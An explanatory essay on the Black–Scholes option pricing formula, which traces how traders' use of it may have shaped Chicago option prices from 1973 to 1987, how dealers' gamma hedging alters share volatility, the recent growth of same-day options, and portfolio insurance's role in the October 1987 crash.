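Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $110 or $90 tomorrow. A call at $100 then pays $10 or nothing. A dealer can get the same two results without an option by borrowing $45 and buying half a share for $50. If the share rises, the half is worth $55, and the dealer repays the loan and has $10 left. If it falls, the half is worth $45, which just covers the loan. This package costs $5, so the call should cost $5 too. If someone offers $6, the dealer can sell the call, buy the package and keep a dollar whatever happens. A trade that makes a profit without risk is called an arbitrage.

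The calculation used the size of the possible price moves but not the chance of a rise. If tomorrow's prices were $120 and $80, the same reasoning would give a call price of $10. Real shares can end up at many prices, so the full argument divides the option's life into very short steps, and at each step the dealer adjusts the number of shares held. That number, half a share in the example, is the option's delta.

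The argument holds only under strict market conditions. Volatility has to be constant and known, or the dealer can't tell which two prices to prepare for. Prices have to move continuously. If the share opens at $70, the half share is worth $35 against a debt of $45, and the hedge has failed before the dealer could adjust it. There can be no commissions, because a dealer who adjusts the hedge constantly would pay them constantly. The dealer also has to be able to borrow without limit at the riskless interest rate and sell borrowed shares without penalty. Finally, the dealer's own orders must not move the share price.

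### One share, one volatility

An option's price depends on future volatility, and past prices are only a guide to it. If the call above is priced at $3.99, solving the formula for volatility gives an implied volatility of 20%.

Now suppose a call on the same share with the same expiry date but a strike of $110 trades at $1.68. The formula gives a price of only $0.95 at a volatility of 20%, and it takes a volatility of 25% to get $1.68. But in the model the share has a single volatility, so a graph of implied volatility against strike price should be flat.

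If the line isn't flat, the model implies that a profit is available. A trader who believes the 20% figure buys the fairly priced $100 call and sells the overpriced $110 call. Their deltas are 0.52 and 0.18, so selling about three $110 calls for each $100 call bought roughly cancels the effect of small moves in the share price. Traders called this spreading, and it was much cheaper than constantly adjusting a holding of shares.

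### Chicago, 1973 to 1987

The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened on 26 April 1973, just before the formula appeared in print. In *Constructing a market, performing theory*, a history of the exchange, MacKenzie and Millo (2003) argue that the theory succeeded because traders used it for arbitrage and the markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate, not because it described existing price patterns.

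Option prices fit the formula poorly at first. Black and Scholes had tested it on the 1966–1969 diaries of a broker in New York's small, informal options market. They found that sellers generally got higher prices than the formula predicted, and that the errors varied systematically with the share's volatility. According to MacKenzie's *An Equation and its Worlds* (2003), when Scholes's student Dan Galai tested the formula on prices from the new exchange, they at first departed from it even further than New York's had.

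Traders then began to carry printed sheets of the formula's prices onto the trading floor, as MacKenzie describes in the 2007 version of *Is Economics Performative?*. Computers of the time were impractical in a shouting crowd, and most traders found programmable calculators too slow, since a delay of a few seconds could lose them a trade. They rolled up the sheets so that only the relevant rows showed and looked at them between deals. Black himself sold the best-known sheets. In 1975 a subscriber paid $300 a month for sheets covering 100 stocks, with three volatility estimates for each, or $15 for a single stock. The sheets also listed deltas, which subscribers needed to work out how many options to trade on each side of a spread.

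Some firms went further and traded in terms of implied volatility. A floor trader for O'Connor and Associates would signal that he could buy options on the oil company Arco "on a 15", meaning at an implied volatility of 15%. A colleague in San Francisco might be able to buy options on Santa Fe, another oil company, on a 13. If the people upstairs thought oil shares were much alike, they could see that the Santa Fe options were the better buy. The dollar prices would have been hard to compare because the shares, strikes and expiry dates all differed. Implied volatility has no meaning without a pricing model, so traders at these firms saw the market partly through the model.

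By the second half of the decade the fit was close. The economist Mark Rubinstein tested it on part of a database that held nearly all the quotations and trades on the Chicago exchange between August 1976 and August 1978. He took pairs of options on the same share with the same expiry date but different strikes, found the single volatility that best fitted both prices, and measured how far off the formula still was. Typical deviations were around 2%, which is small by the standards of social science, though some were much larger. For the invented pair of calls above, with implied volatilities of 20% and 25%, no single volatility brings the formula closer than about 15% to both prices. When options on share indexes were introduced in the 1980s, typical deviations fell to around 1%.

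Rubinstein's method also avoided having to guess what volatility traders expected. This is a strength, but it means the test checks only whether the options on a share imply the same volatility. If they all implied a volatility of 30% while the share's actual volatility was 20%, they would pass the test despite being far too expensive.

### How use could have improved the fit

The simplest way prices came to fit the formula was that traders copied its results. In April 1976 Rubinstein began trading options on the Pacific Stock Exchange in San Francisco, where options trading was new. He walked up to the busiest crowd, compared the market prices on the screen with the formula's prices on the sheet, and found them identical. "I said to myself, 'academics have triumphed'," he told MacKenzie. But the traders were relying heavily on Black's sheets, so the match was no evidence that the formula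 had found the right price. Biggs includes this kind of mistake in his definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy. MacKenzie adds that such an exact match was unusual.

Spreading, which pushes implied volatilities back towards one another, would have had a wider effect. Rubinstein's test measured the same deviations from the flat line that spreaders were paid to find and remove. MacKenzie calls the evidence for this link "only circumstantial", which is fair, because it consists of what traders remember doing and the fact that the deviations shrank at the same time.

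Use of the formula also affected the level of prices and the wider market. Dealers who knew how to hedge could afford to sell options for less, and the lower prices attracted buyers. The formula also helped to make options trading respectable. Regulators had long suspected that options were just bets, but Burton Rissman, the exchange's former counsel, told MacKenzie that after Black–Scholes he never again heard the word "gambling" applied to the options on his exchange. This is one person's recollection, given a quarter of a century later, about an institution he had worked for. Still, a market that regulators tolerate can grow, and a large market makes it easier to trade cheaply, as the formula assumes.

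The model directly affected one of its own assumptions, that traders can borrow freely, because it came to determine who could do so. In 1973 its assumptions about free trading were, in MacKenzie's words, "wildly unrealistic". Commissions were high, the Federal Reserve's Regulation T stopped investors from buying shares entirely on credit, and people who sold borrowed shares lost some or all of the interest on the proceeds. The exchange's market makers, dealers who stand ready to buy and sell, were later allowed to hedge entirely with borrowed money as long as their shareholdings stayed close to the model's delta.

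MacKenzie rejects what he calls the "crude claim" that an arbitrary formula would have worked if sufficiently authoritative people had proposed it (quoted in Healy 2006, *MacKenzie's Engine*). If a formula had priced calls at half the cost of hedging them, traders who sold at its prices would have lost money and stopped. But this rules out only bad formulas. Of the nine services that published option values in 1979, five used Black–Scholes or a variant, and four relied on statistical studies of past option prices. MacKenzie thinks Black–Scholes won partly because it was easy to talk about, with one unknown to argue over, while the leading statistical model had six coefficients. If he is right, its users settled on it for reasons that had little to do with how well it predicted prices.

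### The rival explanations

Prices could have moved towards the formula even if no one had used it. New technology made trading cheaper, as MacKenzie accepts, and cheaper trading lets dealers undercut excessive prices. The new exchange also replaced a handful of New York brokers with many competitors.

The best evidence for competition comes from an older market. *Option markets and implied volatility* (Mixon, 2009) compares brokers' weekly quotations for options on about a dozen American shares from 1873 to 1875 with modern prices. In the 1870s, rich individuals such as Russell Sage sold the options, and small speculators could buy but not sell. For a share with an actual volatility of 30%, Mixon estimates that a one-month option struck at the current price would have had an implied volatility of 54% then and 36% on a modern exchange. If the share price were $100, the option would have cost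 about $6.20 in the 1870s and $4.15 on the modern exchange. The formula gives $3.45 using the actual volatility.

Mixon finds that implied volatility came much closer to actual volatility as soon as the Chicago exchange opened. MacKenzie can name only two market participants who knew the model and were ready to use it at about that time. Many others followed, but over a couple of years. The first fall in the level of prices therefore looks too early for the formula to have caused much of it. Mixon attributes the fall mainly to the exchange and gives the model a secondary role.

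This seems to conflict with Galai's finding that early Chicago prices fitted the formula less well than New York's. Both may be right, since options can become cheaper on average while their prices remain badly inconsistent with one another.

Another rival explanation is that the formula was roughly right all along and only described what traders already knew. In the 1870s, as now, options on more volatile shares cost more, and implied volatilities tended to rise when share prices fell. Sotiropoulos and Rutterford (2014), in *Performativity and Financial Markets*, describe London investors of the late nineteenth century who built packages with the same payoffs as options and judged prices by a measure close to the share's average deviation. Their main source is a pamphlet by a writer named Higgins. But Mixon notes that Higgins admitted that real trades did not follow formal methods like the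 one he proposed. Sotiropoulos and Rutterford don't think this history refutes performativity. They want to extend the idea to practical know-how, which would make it true of nearly any market and so less useful for judging what one formula did.

Mixon's data also give MacKenzie's argument some support. Implied volatilities differed from strike to strike in the 1870s, and they do so again today. The nearly flat line that Rubinstein measured lies between those two periods. If traders left to themselves don't produce a flat line, its appearance needs explaining, and the spread of a formula that predicts one is an obvious candidate. Competition alone would be unlikely to produce one. Without a model, rival dealers can tell that a call at $110 should cost less than a call at $100, but they can't work out that it should cost $0.95 when the other costs $3.99. Dealers who hedged might have learned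 something similar from experience, if share prices behaved much as the model assumes. The comparison is also loose, because the old quotations were only indicative and came from a market that worked very differently.

Competition on the exchange therefore seems to be the better explanation for the early fall in the level of option prices, and use of the formula for the close agreement across strikes.

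### Did the model ever become true?

Brisset (2017), in *On Performativity*, argues that the Black–Scholes model never became self-fulfilling. He takes the crash of October 1987 as empirical proof that the financial world never fitted the theory underlying the formula. Option prices may have matched the formula for some years, but share prices did not move in small, continuous steps with constant volatility, as the theory assumes.

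The best reply is that the use of the model was supposed to bring option prices closer to the formula, and they did move closer. MacKenzie had already written that the theory "did not make itself wholly or permanently true", and that its assumption about share prices had not become more realistic. There was little reason to expect it to, because spreading pushes one option's price towards another's but does nothing to stop a share price from jumping.

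Brisset's objection still holds against anyone who took the close fit as a sign that the model described the market. If share prices can jump, the arbitrage that held option prices to the formula was never riskless. It lasted while traders were willing to treat it as riskless, and the fit got worse after 1987.

MacKenzie uses that deterioration against the view that the formula is simply the correct way to price options and that traders were slow to learn it. If that were true, prices should not have moved away from the formula after traders had learned it. The argument works against the strongest version of the view, but it could still be that the formula was a good approximation for markets that seemed calm, and that in 1987 traders learned about a danger it leaves out.

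### Evidence that would separate the accounts

Each explanation predicts something different about when the fit across strikes improved, and about what happened to the mistakes in Black's sheets.

| Main cause | When agreement across strikes should improve | Effect of errors in Black's sheets on market prices |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the formula | As traders in each crowd take up the sheets | Prices move towards the errors |
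| Cheaper trading | As costs fall, with or without the sheets | None |
| Competition | Soon after an exchange opens | None |
| Formula right from the start | Little change, once poor data are allowed for | None |

The last column offers the sharper test. Black had to estimate each share's future volatility, and some of his estimates must have been wrong. He also had his own rough method of allowing for dividends, which the original formula ignores. Competition and lower costs would move an option's price towards the cost of hedging it, but only use of the sheets would move it towards Black's particular mistakes. Since he issued new sheets every month, a researcher with a set of them and a record of trades could check whether option prices moved towards the new figures when the sheets arrived, on days without other news about the share. Traders might have been reacting to genuine information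 in Black's estimates, so the best evidence would come from cases where his estimate turned out to be worse than the one already implied by the market.

Subscription records would help show whether prices came to fit the formula sooner for options whose traders bought the sheets than for similar options whose traders did not. If they did, falling costs would be a poor explanation, because they reached both groups. Traders who used the rival statistical services provide another comparison. Where they dominated a trading crowd, use of a model should have pulled prices towards different values, and the line of implied volatilities need not have become flat.

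## How hedging changes the volatility it assumes

The Black–Scholes argument assumes that a dealer can adjust a hedge without moving the share price. That fails when many dealers hedge in the same direction. Let hedgers buy $g$ shares for every dollar the price rises and sell $g$ for every dollar it falls, and let each share they buy raise the price by $\lambda$ dollars. If news alone would have moved the price by $n$, the whole move is

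$$\Delta S = n + \lambda g\,\Delta S, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta S = \frac{n}{1-\lambda g}.$$

Hedging stretches or shrinks every move by the same factor, and therefore the volatility as well:

$$\sigma_{\text{actual}} = \frac{\sigma}{1-\lambda g}.$$

Suppose $\lambda g$ is 0.2 and good news raises the price by $1. The hedgers' purchases add 20 cents, their response to those 20 cents adds another 4, and after all the rounds the price is $1.25 higher. A share that would have had a volatility of 20% without hedging now has a volatility of 25%. If $\lambda g$ is −0.2, hedgers sell as the price rises, so it ends up only 83 cents higher and volatility is 16.7%. The arithmetic is the same as for retraining with a feedback strength of β, but each round here is a trade and may take minutes instead of months.

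The formula covers any rule that ties trades to prices. In *The Feedback Effect of Hedging in Portfolio Optimization*, Henry-Labordère derives it for a trader large enough to move the market and finds that volatility can rise or fall, depending on the trader's strategy. A trader who hedges options by buying as the price rises makes the share more volatile. An investor who seeks the least risk for a given profit sells after a rise, which makes the share less volatile.

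### Gamma and the direction of the trades

For an option hedger, $g$ comes from gamma, the rate at which an option's delta changes with the share price. The earlier three-month call, with a strike of $100 on a share at $100 with 20% volatility, has a delta of 0.52 and a gamma of 0.04. A dealer who has sold such calls on a million shares holds 520,000 shares as a hedge. If the price rises to $101, delta rises to 0.56 and the dealer has to buy another 40,000. If it falls to $99, the dealer sells about as many. So $g$ is 40,000, and if buying 100,000 shares pushes the price up by 50 cents, $\lambda g$ is 0.2.

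A dealer who has bought the calls, rather than sold them, gains when the share rises, so the dealer hedges by selling borrowed shares, and has to sell more after a rise and buy some back after a fall. Puts have the same effect as calls, because a put and a call with the same strike and expiry date have the same gamma. Traders say that someone who has bought options is "long gamma" and someone who has sold them is "short gamma". If $\Gamma$ is the gamma of the hedgers' combined option position, then $g = -\Gamma$.

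Every option has a buyer and a seller, and if both hedged, their trades in the share would cancel. The effect of hedging on volatility therefore depends only on the net position of the people who hedge. These are mostly market makers, since frequent trading costs the public too much. Their hedging reduces the share's volatility when the public has sold them more options than it has bought, and increases it when the public is the net buyer.

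The two effects are not symmetrical. With the same $\lambda$ and the same calls, the formula gives:

| Calls held or sold by hedgers, in millions of shares | Volatility if hedgers sold them | Volatility if hedgers bought them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 100% | 11.1% |
| 5 | no finite answer | 10% |

At five million shares, $\lambda g$ reaches 1 and the formula implies that the price goes to infinity. The actual rise would be limited, because hedgers who sold calls on five million shares already hold 2.6 million and can never need more than five million. Their remaining purchases could raise the price by at most $12. Gamma also shrinks as the price moves away from the strike. The formula fails when $\lambda g$ is near 1 because it assumes that hedgers respond to a large move in the same proportion as to a small one.

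Theorists limit this feedback in different ways. *Option Pricing in Illiquid Markets with Jumps* (2019), which adds sudden price jumps to the model, assumes that the product of market impact and the trader's strongest response stays below 1. In *Beta-Dependent Gamma Feedback and Endogenous Volatility Amplification in Option Markets*, Dai (2025) instead has the hedgers' effect on the price approach a limit and their positions shrink as price moves accumulate. The price can then move a long way before it settles, as in a "gamma squeeze", when dealers who have sold calls buy more of a share as it rises. Dai's derivation and simulations show that such a path is possible, but not how often real shares follow one.

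### What the fuller models add

The short derivation takes λ as given. After the crash of 1987, several theorists built models that derive it from other traders' demand. *Does Option Trading Have a Pervasive Impact on Underlying Stock Prices?* (Pearson, Poteshman and White, 2006) compares their formulas. Frey and Stremme, Sircar and Papanicolaou, and Schönbucher and Wilmott analysed essentially the same model. It has "reference traders", who buy less as the price rises and whose demand also fluctuates at random, and "program traders", who follow a fixed rule, such as one for hedging an option.

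A simple version leads to their result. Suppose the reference traders always put a total of $Y$ dollars into the share, where $Y$ fluctuates with volatility $\sigma$. There are $M$ shares, and the hedgers' options have a combined delta of $\Delta$, so the hedgers hold $-\Delta$ shares and everyone else holds $M+\Delta$. The price has to satisfy $S(M+\Delta) = Y$. Since $\Delta$ itself changes with $S$, working out how far $S$ moves when $Y$ does gives

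$$\sigma_{\text{actual}} = \sigma\,\frac{M+\Delta}{M+\Delta+S\,\Gamma}.$$

Suppose a company has 100 million shares trading at $100. If hedgers have sold three-month calls on 5 million of them, their hedging raises volatility from 20% to about 25%. λ is higher when hedgers already own a lot of the stock, because fewer shares are left in other people's hands and the hedgers' next purchase moves the price further. Volatility also varies even if the news is perfectly steady, because gamma depends on the share price and the time left until the options expire. Using a formula that assumes constant volatility therefore makes volatility vary, which is counterperformativity in MacKenzie's sense.

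Platen and Schweizer, and Frey in a later model, get a volatility of $\sigma/(1+\rho S\Gamma)$, where $\rho$ measures how sensitive the price is to the hedgers' trades and must be estimated. In *Perfect hedging under endogenous permanent market impacts*, Fukasawa and Stadje (2017) write that such models explain why hedging can raise volatility, but are of little practical use because their parameters are so hard to estimate.

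*When Hedging Changes the Payoff* (Itkin and Sánchez-Betancourt, 2026) examines the feedback at an option's expiry, when the hedger's own purchases help set the price that determines what the option pays. Suppose a dealer has sold calls at $100 on a million of the shares from the last section, which will be worth $110 or $90 tomorrow. If the dealer's trades had no effect on the price, the right hedge would be 500,000 shares. If buying a million shares raises the price by $4, the dealer needs a holding that is still correct after its own effect on the price, which is 625,000 shares. Buying them lifts the two possible prices to $112.50 and $92.50, so the call pays $12.50 or nothing, and $12.50 divided by the $20 gap between the prices is 0.625. If the price impact is strong enough, hedging can make an option pay out that would otherwise have expired worthless.

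Itkin and Sánchez-Betancourt fit their one-step model to calls on a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of American shares. One day before expiry, the model accounts for 85% of the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices for options with strikes close to the fund's price. This suggests that dealers charge for the impact of their hedges, but a fit to option prices does not measure any change in the fund's volatility.

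Modern option prices are also evidence against giving hedging too large a role. Bayraktar, Horst and Sircar (2008), in *Queueing Theoretic Approaches to Financial Price Fluctuations*, point out that under sensible conditions the hedging models predict the reverse of the pattern in these prices. Implied volatility tends to be lowest for strikes near the current price and higher further away, a pattern that traders call a smile. But if hedgers have sold options with a $100 strike, gamma is largest when the share is near $100, so hedging raises volatility most there. Options struck near the current price should then have the highest implied volatility.

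Bayraktar and colleagues, including Sircar, who built one of the models, conclude that hedging is probably a secondary influence on option prices, behind price jumps and volatility that varies for other reasons. This is a good objection to the claim that hedging explains the smile. It is a weaker objection to the claim that hedging alters the volatility of shares, since a larger effect could easily hide a modest one. The frown also depends on hedgers being net sellers of options. If they are net buyers, the same reasoning makes volatility lowest near the strike.

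### Market makers' gamma and the next day's price move

To test the theory, researchers need to know who owns the options. Pearson and colleagues used the Chicago Board Options Exchange's daily records from 1990 to 2001, which showed the open positions of the public and of firms trading for themselves. Since all positions in an option sum to zero, they could find the market makers' position by subtraction. They then calculated its gamma with the Black–Scholes formula and, following the models, scaled it by the share price and the number of shares.

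One study sorted each stock's trading days into ten groups by market makers' gamma. The stock moved about one percentage point more, up or down, after days in the lowest-gamma group than after days in the highest. This could happen without any hedging, however, because investors who learn that a stock is about to become volatile will buy options on it. Market makers will sell them those options, which lowers the market makers' gamma just before the volatility arrives.

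Pearson and colleagues concentrated on options that market makers had held five trading days earlier, because the gamma of those options changes as the share price drifts towards or away from a strike, not because of new orders from well-informed investors. In regressions on 2,308 stocks that also allowed for the size of recent price moves, gamma still predicted the size of the next day's move. A rise of one standard deviation in gamma went with a move 37 basis points (0.37 percentage points) smaller, which is about 12% of the average daily move of 310 basis points.

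BloombergQuint's *Day Traders, Nasdaq Whales Show Market-Moving Clout With Options* later reported that hedging caused about 12% of a stock's daily move. The draft uses similar wording, which is easy to misread. The 12% is the difference a sizeable change in gamma makes, in either direction. Market makers' gamma was positive on average, so on a typical day their hedging should have made moves smaller. The figure may also be too high, because it multiplies an effect estimated from *changes* in the gamma of old positions by the standard deviation of gamma itself, which probably varies more.

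In the formula, 12% more volatility corresponds to a $\lambda g$ of about 0.11. By the same estimate, the lowest gamma in the record would add about 120 basis points to the average stock's move the next day, which puts $\lambda g$ near 0.3. Ordinary hedging of ordinary shares in the 1990s was therefore well below the breakdown at $\lambda g = 1$.

In the finished study, published under the same title, Ni, Pearson and colleagues (2021) conclude that market makers' hedging affects both volatility and the probability of large moves. The dependence on sign also explains why earlier researchers, comparing shares before and after an exchange introduced options on them, found no overall change in volatility once they used proper comparison groups. If hedging lowers the volatility of some shares and raises that of others, or does both to one share at different times, the average effect can be close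 to zero.

The formula treats all the rounds of hedging as simultaneous. If they take time, short-gamma hedging should make a price move continue for a while, and long-gamma hedging should partly reverse it. *Gamma Fragility*, a working paper on dealers' positions in a large panel of stocks, finds this pattern within the trading day. The effect of gamma depends on how hard the stock is to trade, as it should if $\lambda$ and $g$ multiply each other.

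### Options that expire the same day

Gamma grows as expiry approaches. If the share stays at $100, the $100 call has a gamma of 0.04 with three months left and 0.32 with one trading day left, so the same price move requires eight times as much hedging. This is why "0DTEs", options with zero days to expiration, worried people when trading in them grew rapidly. They rose from 5% of S&P 500 option volume in 2016 to about half in 2024, according to Xiao (2024) on the Bank of England's staff blog, and Itkin and Sánchez-Betancourt give 59% for 2025.

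The study with the strongest causal evidence, by Greg Adams and colleagues, finds that these options make the index less volatile. Quantpedia's *Do S&P500 0DTEs Options Increase Market Volatility?* quotes it at length. Until May 2022, S&P 500 options did not expire on every weekday, so the study could compare days that had same-day options with Tuesdays and Thursdays that did not. Intraday volatility was 60 annualized basis points lower on days with same-day options, for example 15.0% instead of 15.6%. The difference between weekdays disappeared once these options traded every business day, which makes it hard to attribute to anything else about Tuesdays and Thursdays. In the formula, a $\lambda g$ of only −0.04 lowers volatility from 15.6% to 15.0%.

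The calming effect comes mainly from options that investors traded days or weeks earlier. Market makers were net buyers of these options, whose gamma grew as they reached their expiry day. Adams and colleagues measure how much market makers must buy when the index falls by 1%. On the expiry day, old positions raised this measure by 24 basis points, while new trades in same-day options raised it by only 3. When market makers' gamma was higher, volatility was lower over the next ten minutes and price moves reversed more strongly. Both effects faded after about an hour.

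The size of these trades is less clear. Adams and colleagues express the measure as a fraction of S&P 500 shares and find that the presence of same-day options raises it by 0.15 percentage points overall. Taken literally, that would mean tens of billions of dollars of buying when the index falls 1%. Cboe, which runs the exchange, gives much smaller figures. Its *Much Ado About 0DTEs* put market makers' net gamma exposure in 2023 at between $170 million and $670 million, when about $400 billion of S&P futures traded each day. Its *0DTEs Decoded* found in 2025 that the hedging came to at most 0.2% of daily trading. Cboe earns money from these options, so it has an interest in small numbers, but the gap is probably too wide for bias alone to explain. The weekday comparison doesn't depend on either measure, but the claim that hedging is what lowers volatility does, because trades as small as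 Cboe describes would be unlikely to move the index.

A University of Utah team, however, looked at the S&P 500 in five-minute intervals over a decade and found wider swings when people traded more same-day options, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Zero Day Options Are Reordering the Way the Stock Market Behaves*. Jonathan Brogaard, a member of the team, thought this was compatible with a JPMorgan analysis in which the options muted volatility, because swings that reverse before the close barely show in closing prices. That doesn't reconcile the Utah result with Adams and colleagues, who also measured volatility within the day. But Adams and colleagues compared days with and without the options, while the Utah team compared heavy trading with light. The link with volume is harder to interpret because turbulence can itself bring in traders who want same-day protection.

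A Princeton undergraduate thesis, *0DTE Options and Intraday Volatility* (2026), finds that market makers' gamma adds nothing meaningful to forecasts of intraday volatility. A real effect of 4% could still be too small to improve a forecast much. On present evidence, same-day options probably calmed the index slightly on average in the years before May 2022, when they made up a smaller part of the market. Xiao stresses that the damping depends on market makers' net position, so the result gives little assurance about a day when they have sold more of these options than they have bought.

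### Calibrating to other people's hedges

A dealer who estimates volatility from recent prices is partly measuring how other dealers have been hedging. Return to the calls on a million shares, with $\lambda g$ at 0.2 and volatility at 25%. The dealers who sold them notice the 25% and put it into the formula in place of 20%. For an option struck at the current price, gamma falls in proportion as volatility rises, so they now trade less and volatility drops to 23.8%. They refit again, and the process settles where

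$$\sigma = \frac{20}{1 - 4/\sigma}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \sigma = 24.$$

Volatility is stable at 24%, so the model passes its backtests. But 4 of those 24 percentage points come from hedging and will disappear when the calls expire, unless somebody sells new ones. If the same dealers had bought the calls, volatility would have settled at 16%.

Recalibration softens the feedback in this example because the strike is at the current price. For a call struck at $120, raising the volatility in the formula from 20% to 25% increases gamma from 0.008 to 0.012. Dealers who had sold those calls would trade more after recalibrating, which would drive volatility up further.

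Hedgers are at risk if the market's net position changes sign. Suppose market makers have been long gamma for a year and measured volatility is 16%. At that volatility, the three-month call is worth $3.19. A dealer who sells it at that price will be short gamma. If enough others do the same, volatility rises to 24% and the call costs about $4.78 to hedge, even though nothing about the company has changed. The 16% figure was correct for a market in which hedgers owned options, but it led dealers to sell options too cheaply.

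Option buyers can make the opposite mistake. Fukasawa and Stadje cite an account by Richard Bookstaber, a former risk manager at Salomon Brothers, of a huge loss the firm made in Japan in the late 1990s. In their telling, buyers of a large amount of put options hedged them by buying shares as prices fell and selling as they rose. These trades dampened price movements, so the buyers had paid for more volatility than they got. In the example above, someone who bought the call at 20% volatility for $3.99 and then hedged it in a market where volatility settled at 16% would lose about a fifth of the price. This is one insider's explanation, reported second-hand, and it doesn't establish how much of the fall in volatility came from the hedging.

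Nobody can tell from price history alone how much of the 24% comes from hedging, and most banks that calibrate a volatility model have only the prices. A researcher who also has records of who holds the options can estimate the effect from daily changes in gamma, which occur as prices pass strikes and options expire. *0DTE Index Options and Market Volatility* (Vasquez, Amaya and colleagues, 2025) does this for the S&P 500. It uses proprietary trade data to work out market makers' gamma, fits models that relate volatility to it, and then simulates the same market without the effect of gamma.

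## Portfolio insurance and the crash of 1987

In the 1980s American pension funds began to use portfolio insurance, a service in which an adviser imitates a put on a fund's whole portfolio by selling as prices fall and buying back as they rise. Dealers who are short gamma because they have sold options trade the same way, and in both cases the trades make price moves larger.

*Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions* (Shiller, 1988) traces the technique to the Black–Scholes paper of 1973 and the name to a 1980 article by the economist Hayne Leland. Leland and Mark Rubinstein, who had tested the formula on Chicago prices, became the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance. Most advisers sold stock index futures instead of the fund's shares. These futures are contracts to trade a standard basket of shares on a later date at a price agreed now. A single futures sale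 is quicker and cheaper than selling hundreds of different shares.

### How much an insured fund sells

Suppose a fund owns a million units of a share index at $100 each and wants protection for a year against a fall below $90. At a volatility of 20% and an interest rate of zero, a put on all million units would cost $3.6 million by the Black–Scholes formula. The fund doesn't buy the put. It sells futures on as many units as the put's delta requires, and adjusts the number as the price moves. If the price falls soon after the start, its position changes like this:

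| Price of the index | Units sold through futures | Sold since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 265,000 | |
| $95 | 355,000 | 90,000 |
| $90 | 460,000 | 105,000 |

A 5% fall makes the fund sell 9% of its holding, and a 10% fall makes it sell nearly 20%. If volatility really is 20%, the fund should lose about $3.6 million by selling after falls and buying back after rises, although it never pays that sum to anyone. Its real floor is therefore about $86 million.

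The plan also needs prices to move in small steps. If the index drops from $100 to $80 overnight, a real put gains $9.3 million, but futures on 265,000 units gain only $5.3 million.

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), usually called the Brady Commission, found that a typical portfolio insurance model required a fund to sell more than 20% of its shares after a 10% fall in the market. It estimated that such programmes covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, so a 10% fall would lead to sales of at least $12 billion to $18 billion. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) reports that in the month before the crash, average daily trading was about $10 billion on the New York Stock Exchange and another $10 billion in S&P 500 futures. The insured funds' sales alone would have equalled more than half of a normal day's trading in the two markets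 combined.

### The record of October 1987

Prices began to fall on Wednesday 14 October, after a poor trade figure and a proposed tax law that hurt the shares of takeover candidates. By Friday's close the market was down about 10%. According to the Brady Commission, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion of shares by then but had sold less than $4 billion. One client had followed its adviser's instructions exactly, and over the weekend the adviser told it to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

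On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% and S&P 500 futures fell 29%. The insurers sold futures on $4 billion of shares, which was more than 40% of futures trading, excluding trades by market makers on the floor. They also sold nearly $2 billion of shares directly, a little under a tenth of the day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange. These sales were a small part of what their models required, which the commission put at $20 billion to $30 billion for the whole episode.

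Its tables also show what other large traders did. Adding the stock exchange and the futures market together gives these totals for Monday, in billions of dollars:

| Group | Sold | Bought | Net sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio insurers | 5.8 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| Mutual funds | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Hedge funds and other short-term traders | 4.3 | 5.8 | −1.5 |
| Other pension funds | 1.5 | 1.9 | −0.4 |
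| Other financial institutions | 1.9 | 3.0 | −1.1 |

Mutual funds and short-term traders sold heavily, and one mutual fund group accounted for about a quarter of the stock exchange's volume in the first half hour. But over the whole day, only the insurers sold much more than they bought. The tables leave out individuals, smaller institutions and some large brokers. They also don't show the order of trades, so a hedge fund that sold in the morning and bought back at lower prices counts as a buyer. In *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, Rubinstein (1988) used a different measure and put the insurers' share at perhaps 12% of the change in net sold positions. He thought they were unlikely to have contributed substantially to the crash.

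Index arbitrage normally keeps futures and share prices close together. When futures are cheap, arbitrageurs buy them and sell the shares in the index. This stops futures from falling further, but it also passes the insurers' selling on to the stock exchange. After about 2 p.m. on Monday, the exchange's automated order system was running so late that many arbitrageurs stopped using it. Futures then fell as much as 20 index points below the shares. Around noon on Tuesday, futures prices implied a Dow of about 1,400, while the actual Dow was just above 1,700.

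At 12:15 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended trading in the futures, which cut most insurers off from the market, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures reopened just after 1 p.m., the insurers resumed selling and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The halt was close to an experiment in removing the insurers' selling, but their absence may not explain the whole swing. The halt also removed a cheaper alternative to buying shares and hid the futures' discount to share prices, which was frightening investors.

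The Securities and Exchange Commission gave portfolio insurance less weight. In a passage that Shiller quotes, it concluded that futures trading and the strategies based on it were a significant factor in accelerating the crash but not its "sole cause".

### How a small sale could cause a large fall

Leland and Rubinstein defended portfolio insurance with a simple calculation, which Kyle and Obizhaeva quote. On 19 October the insurers sold 0.2% of the value of the American stock market, and prices fell by 20%. Most economists thought that selling 1% of a company's shares lowered the price by 1% at most. By that rule, the insurers' sales were about a hundred times too small to cause the fall.

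In *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, Gennotte and Leland (1990) start from the fact that investors learn from prices. A fall in prices normally attracts buyers because shares look cheap. But if investors suspect that the sellers know something they don't, they lower their estimate of what the shares are worth, and the shares no longer look cheap.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose investors buy $10 billion of shares for every 1% by which they think the market is underpriced, and insurers sell $1.2 billion for every 1% that prices fall, in line with the Brady Commission's lower figure. Someone then sells $2 billion of shares for reasons unrelated to their value.

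| Part of any fall that investors put down to bad news | Fall without insurers | Fall with insurers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.23% |
| 80% | 1% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 2% | a crash |

When everyone knows that the sellers have no special information, insurance hardly matters. If investors instead attribute 80% of any fall to bad news, a 1% fall makes shares look only 0.2% too cheap and attracts $2 billion of buying. The insurers' sales absorb $1.2 billion of that, so prices have to fall 2.5% before the original $2 billion of shares finds buyers. If investors attribute 90% of any fall to bad news, each further 1% fall attracts $1 billion of buying and $1.2 billion of selling. No nearby price balances buying and selling, so the fall continues until the insurers have little left to sell. Gennotte and Leland find such sudden falls in a full model where investors draw rational conclusions from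 prices, even when hedging is a small part of the market.

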